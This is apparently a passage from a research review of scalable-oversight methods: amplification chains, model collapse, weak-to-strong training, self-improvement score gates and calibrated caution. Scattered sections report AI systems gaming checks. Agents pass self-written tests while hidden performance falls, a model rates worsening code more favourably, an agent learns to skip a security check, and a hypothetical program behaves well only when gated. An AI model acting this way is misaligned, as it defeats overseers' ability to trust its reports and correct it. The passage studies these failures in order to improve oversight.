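Hidden flaws are more dangerous. Suppose that one in five apparent successes at the first step leaves a flaw in the new overseer, and that a flawed overseer succeeds only 30% of the time. The two-step chain then succeeds 51% of the time, which removes nearly all its advantage over a single step. The games don't measure this risk. In Backdoor Code, for example, the overseer wins by detecting the backdoor, but turning the model that wrote it into a trustworthy overseer would take further training, which the calculation leaves out.

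Success rates may also change along the chain. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and recommends remeasuring a checker's error rate whenever the model it checks changes. A chain would therefore need new measurements at every step, on tasks with known answers. Adding more AI judges to each step may not help if they miss the same errors.

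Other differences between models may matter as much as differences in ability. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well one model's disagreement reveals another's mistakes. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the size of the ability gap had no clear effect (correlation 0.12, p = 0.71), and the best results came from models of the same size but different families. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, stronger checkers did better (correlation 0.63, p = 0.03). Switching between model families along a chain might therefore catch some flaws that a single family would pass on, but it can't supply facts that the overseer lacks.

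## Repeated distillation: trained systems, score gates and fixed anchors

Calculations about chains of overseers leave out the training that turns one model into the next. Whether mistakes build up over repeated distillation depends largely on whether something outside the loop keeps correcting them.

### The 2018 amplification experiments

Christiano and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, on five tasks:

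- Apply a permutation of 64 items up to 63 times.
- Find the value of a variable in a list of 64 definitions, some of which refer to earlier ones.
- Add up a function's values over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern, such as those with 0 as the first digit and 1 as the fourth.
- Find the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links.
- Work out which of several separate trees contains a given point.

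A hand-written algorithm replaced the person. A second network learned to imitate the algorithm's choices and produced the training answers, and the model learned from those answers in parallel. The second network needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the algorithm per task, and generating the training answers roughly doubled the computation per question.

In the permutation task, ability spreads from small numbers of applications to larger ones. To apply a permutation 50 times, the algorithm queries the model for the result of 25 applications, then for the result of 25 more from that point. Two or three applications need only single lookups, which always return the right answer, so the training answers for these are right from the start. Once the model has learned them, the training answers for four to seven applications become mostly right, and the same pattern continues up to 32 to 63 applications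 at the fifth level.

Christiano and colleagues found that the model was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, and that the amplified system at each level was slightly less accurate than the model one level below. Each answer uses two answers from the level below, so the error roughly doubles per level. There are only five levels, and if distillation adds 0.1 percentage points of error at each, the error rates are about 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.5% and 3.1%.

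### Why exact lookups matter

More rounds of training don't make these errors worse, because the lookups return the right answer in every round, however poor the model is. This keeps the training answers at the lowest level correct, and the correction moves up one level at a time. If each lookup were independently wrong 1% of the time, applying a permutation 63 times would involve at least one wrong lookup 47% of the time. In a real oversight scheme, the lowest level consists of human judgements about small questions. People sometimes make mistakes, and they may make the same mistake every time.

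The exact lookups also made the experiment's measure of progress more reliable. Training moved on to larger problems whenever the model matched at least 85% of its training answers. Matching these answers was a reasonable sign of accuracy here because the lookups tied them to the truth. The same rule would also move a model on to larger problems if it had learned to reproduce a person's mistakes.

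### Copies of copies

Suppose each model learns from its predecessor's answers, with no amplification and no lookups. We can measure the gap between two models by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. If each model is within ε of the one before, the model after g generations is within gε of the original. At 1% per generation, 20 generations could move it by up to 20%. The errors may partly cancel, but nothing in the process makes them cancel.

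Rare answers are especially likely to be lost. Suppose 1% of a model's holiday plans mention passport delays, and each new model learns from 100 plans written by the last. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions passport delays, in which case no later model will mention them either. If p is the share of plans that mention them, p(1 − p) measures diversity. Its expected value is multiplied by 1 − 1/100 in each generation, so it halves about every 69 generations. Eventually, either all the plans mention passport delays or none do.

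This is a simple case of model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the decline of successive generative models as they train on more and more AI-generated data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that training indiscriminately on such data makes rare events vanish and narrows a model's behaviour, and later theoretical work found that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. But *Context Collapse* also cites an assessment that many catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training set-ups.

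More recent theoretical results are more favourable for training that keeps some real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing clean data into each round reduces collapse for several classes of simple model. This is compatible with the 0.1% result, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) notes that earlier proofs of convergence require the stock of real data to keep growing, and that sufficiently effective checking of synthetic data can also reduce collapse.

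Real data serves the same purpose here as exact lookups did in the 2018 experiments. Oversight schemes without such a source of correct answers have to rely more on checking.

### Weak-to-strong chains

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong training in 2023. A strong model learns from a weaker model's answers, in the hope that it will use what it already knows to do better than its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that the teacher's accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) limit the student, and that too much training leads the student to copy the teacher's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a misaligned teacher can also pass on its misalignment.

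*Trust Functions* (2026) tested a chain in which each student became the next teacher. The chain ran from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. The training examples came from the chess site Lichess. One version used all of each teacher's answers, while the other used a learned filter to decide which answers to trust.

| Chain | First student | Second student | Third student |
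|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Filtered answers | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |

Scores rose at every step, even without the filter. The filter's advantage was 6.8 points for the first student, 5.9 for the second and 9.1 for the third. But later students were also larger, so these scores don't show how much of the improvement came from better teaching. A chain can improve because each new model is more capable, even while students inherit their teachers' errors.

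### Judging better than producing

A model can also train on its own answers after discarding the ones it judges bad. This can help only if the model's judgement adds something that its first attempt lacked. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measures this generation-verification gap as the rise in accuracy when a model filters its own answers.

The gap varies widely and can be negative. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one filtering method raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model but lowered it by 5.6 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. When the larger model compared its answers in a knockout tournament instead, accuracy rose by 3.2 points.

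*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap isn't universal and that models may get worse when they correct themselves without outside feedback. Problem difficulty also matters. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model with four billion parameters taught itself to do better on logic puzzles about two or three people who each either always lie or always tell the truth. Without being given the right answers, it couldn't progress to puzzles with six to eight people.

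*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports on a model trained for five rounds on its own solutions to GSM8K problems. The table shows its accuracy on MATH-500, a harder test, where it started at 45.5%.

| Solutions kept for training | Best round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.8% | 41.4% |
| Right final answer | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Agrees with majority vote | 49.0% | 48.0% |
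| Right answer and passes reasoning checks | 51.2% | 51.2% |

All four versions improved in the first round, but only the one with reasoning checks was still improving in the fifth, so a single successful round is weak evidence of how the loop will behave later. In the first round, the reasoning checks rejected about a third of the solutions that had reached the right answer.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, treat the gap as a form of potential energy that drives improvement and runs down as it does so. Let s be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and v its average uncertainty about the answers it selects as best. They assume that

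ds/dt = −αE and dv/dt = −βE,

where E rises with the gap s − v, and α is larger than β. With a linear approximation for E, the gap shrinks exponentially towards a limit. The quantity βs − αv never changes, so the starting point determines where training ends. For example, if s starts at 3, v starts at 2 and s falls twice as fast, they meet at 1 if the gap closes completely.

The exponential curves fitted well, and accuracy rose as uncertainty fell. On one set of mathematics problems used in training, the small model Phi-4-mini improved from 30.3% to 45.1%. But Sun and colleagues chose the equations to describe the process and didn't derive them from how networks learn. More importantly, s and v measure confidence, not correctness, so the gap would be zero for the model that always answers "Alaska".

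### Gates on a recorded score

AlphaGo Zero accepted a new player only after it had won enough games against the old one. *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test where no outside result is available. The method leaves the model unchanged and edits its harness, meaning the prompts, stored skills and memory that guide it. Before each task, a reviewer turns the instructions into a checklist. The score is the percentage of checks that the work passes. Some checks run automatically, and a language model judges the rest.

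GUARD accepts an edit only if the average score rises by more than the average harm, which is the total points lost on tasks whose scores fell, divided by the number of all tasks. This means total gains must be more than twice total losses, apart from an allowance for noise. Suppose there are ten tasks, and an edit gains 40 points across some of them but loses 15 on another. The average rises by 2.5 points and the harm is 1.5, so GUARD accepts the edit. If the loss is 20 points, the rise and the harm are both 2, so GUARD rejects it.

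The main theorem follows directly. On a fixed set of tasks, the recorded average rises when GUARD accepts an edit and stays the same otherwise. Because it never falls and can't exceed 100, it must converge. But it may converge well below 100, and the score on a particular task can keep falling if the scores on the others rise enough.

A recorded score also includes luck. GUARD doesn't rerun the current harness when it tests a new one, so a lucky result stays on the record. The theorem therefore has a second part, which bounds the expected score when the noise in different runs is independent. This bound subtracts a margin of

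2σ√(2 ln(2n/δ)/m),

where σ measures the noise, n is the number of harnesses tested, m is the number of task runs per harness and δ is the accepted chance of error. With ten harnesses, 30 runs each, δ = 5% and the largest possible σ for scores between 0 and 100, the margin is 63 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 13,300 runs per harness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound gives no useful guarantee at the number of tasks they used.

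The experiments give better grounds for confidence. Across several benchmarks, all 19 edits that GUARD accepted after running the tasks did at least as well as the original harness on separate test tasks, and 15 did better. In another comparison, accuracy was 66.5% with the gate, 56.1% without it and 65.8% for the unedited harness. On 43 calendar software tasks, GUARD raised accuracy from 71.9% to 80.8%, but this was the best of five versions tried on the same tasks, and the five averaged 77.1%.

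These results suggest that the checklist tracked correctness fairly well on tasks with clear instructions. It tracks alignment only insofar as the reviewer writes checks for the relevant requirements. For example, a hotel-booking checklist might cover the dates and price but not whether the agent misled the hotel to get a discount.

### When the score rises and the work gets worse

A gate can fail even if its measurements are exact. Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) with a program that a benchmark tests under a time limit. For example, the program might initially solve all ten tasks but exceed the limit on each, so its score is 0. Each revision makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve another on which it was still too slow. After five revisions, the score has risen to 5, but the program can solve only five tasks even with unlimited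 time. GUARD's rule would accept every revision because no recorded score drops.

Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the damage here. They also prove that if candidates can be arbitrary programs, no fully automated gate can always reach a verdict, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. A candidate could run the gate on itself, then behave badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, but it also doesn't show that the person would judge correctly.

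Other work finds less contrived failures. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that agents can keep passing tests they write themselves while their performance on hidden tests is low or falling. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), an AI judge was supposed to measure how much of a property was present, but in nine of 37 configurations it returned the same score regardless of the amount. The researchers had assumed the judge worked because it always produced a score. This kind of fault is easy to detect by removing the property and checking whether the score changes.

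*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model's reviews of code became more favourable as the code got worse. It also reports an experiment in which an agent learned from a contaminated benchmark to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited this behaviour and kept it even after further training on a clean benchmark.

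Better tests can reduce these risks. In one comparison that Pu and colleagues cite, specially designed tests rejected 59.9% of revisions that changed a program's behaviour, while the project's own tests rejected 25.3%. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses a gate that aims to keep the rate of false improvements below a chosen limit over the whole run, judging improvement by the expected score on all tasks of the relevant kind. This protects against lucky samples but doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing.

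### A fixed teacher in every round

A loop can also keep returning to the same reference. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Recursive Meta-Distillation*, have each new student learn from a mixture of the previous student and an original teacher that never changes. Let T and S be the probabilities that the teacher and the current student give to each answer, and let w be the teacher's weight. The next student learns

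wT + (1 − w)S.

The mixture's difference from the teacher is (1 − w)(S − T), so the distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − w in every round. The students therefore approach the teacher's policy from any starting point, and it is the only policy that another round leaves unchanged. Flouro and Chadwick prove this for Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, assuming that each student can learn the mixture exactly.

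If each round of learning adds an error of up to ε in total variation distance, the students end up within ε/w of the teacher. With w = 0.3 and ε = 1%, that is about 3.3%. Without the teacher, the bound would grow by one percentage point each round. Flouro and Chadwick give the same formula for Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the step that adds the errors doesn't generally work for that measure. They ran no experiments.

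The theorem describes how close the student gets to the teacher, which helps only if the teacher is right. Suppose a traveller asks whether Alaska or Bali is warm in February. The teacher wrongly answers Alaska 20% of the time, and the first student does so only 5% of the time. With w = 0.3, the students change as follows.

| Round | Distance from teacher | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 points | 5.0% |
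| 1 | 10.5 points | 9.5% |
| 3 | 5.1 points | 14.9% |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 17.5% |
| 10 | 0.4 points | 19.6% |

The progress measure improves in every round while the error rate almost quadruples. Flouro and Chadwick consider convergence to the teacher desirable because ordinary distillation aims to copy a teacher faithfully. Oversight schemes, however, aim to produce models better than their first teacher.

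With amplification, the student can end up with a lower error than the teacher, but the teacher still keeps that error higher than it would otherwise be. Suppose amplification halves the student's error before each mixture, and distillation then adds one percentage point. The error settles at 2% without the teacher and at 10.8% with the same flawed teacher and w = 0.3.

The teacher is more useful when amplification makes errors worse. Without a teacher, the error in this model grows indefinitely if each amplification multiplies it by 1.2. With w = 0.3 the error levels off at about 44%, and reducing it to 22% requires w = 0.8. A fixed teacher can therefore make a loop stable and still leave it less accurate than the teacher.

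*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that when a strong model's own predictions and a weaker model's labels both have systematic errors, no mixture of the two will generally converge on the truth. A better anchor would be a set of questions with independently known answers, like the lookups in the 2018 experiments, though it would directly correct only errors on those questions.

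### Adjusting caution to observed harm

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a guarantee to an agent's actions instead of its training. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, the agent always has a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score each possible action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

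usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ is the current level of caution. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates

λ(new) = λ + η(loss − τ),

where τ is the target loss rate and η is the step size. With τ = 5% and η = 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.095, and each safe action lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 safe actions to cancel the effect of one loss.

Let L be a level of caution at which the agent always chooses the fallback. The theorem states that, after n actions, the average loss is at most

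τ + [(L − λ₀)/η + 1]/n,

where λ₀ is the initial level of caution and isn't above L + η. The proof uses λ as a running account of past losses. Once λ reaches L, the agent takes the fallback, which causes no loss, so λ can't rise any further. It can therefore never exceed L + η, and this limits how far total losses can get ahead of the target. With L = 2 and λ₀ = 0, the bound allows 21 losses beyond the 5% target. The average loss is then at most 26% after 100 actions, 7.1% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000.

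This holds for any sequence of situations, even if an adversary chooses them. The overseers don't have to be accurate either, but for each action other than the fallback, at least one overseer must give a score different from the fallback's. Poor overseers make the agent less useful, because it must be more cautious to avoid harmful actions and so rejects more good ones. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, violation rates stayed close to their targets.

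The guarantee requires a fallback that never causes a loss and an accurate report of the loss after each action. Overman and Bayati show that delays and random errors in the reports weaken the guarantee only slightly. Systematic errors are more serious, because if a judge notices only one in five harmful actions, a reported loss rate of 5% means a true rate of 25%. A capable agent might also cause the kinds of harm that the judge can't recognise.

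An average also does not show when losses occur or how bad the worst ones are. The bound would allow an agent that had taken 1,000 safe actions to cause 50 losses in a row. Each loss counts for at most 1, so a catastrophe may affect the average no more than a minor violation does. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and should be used alongside monitoring of individual actions.
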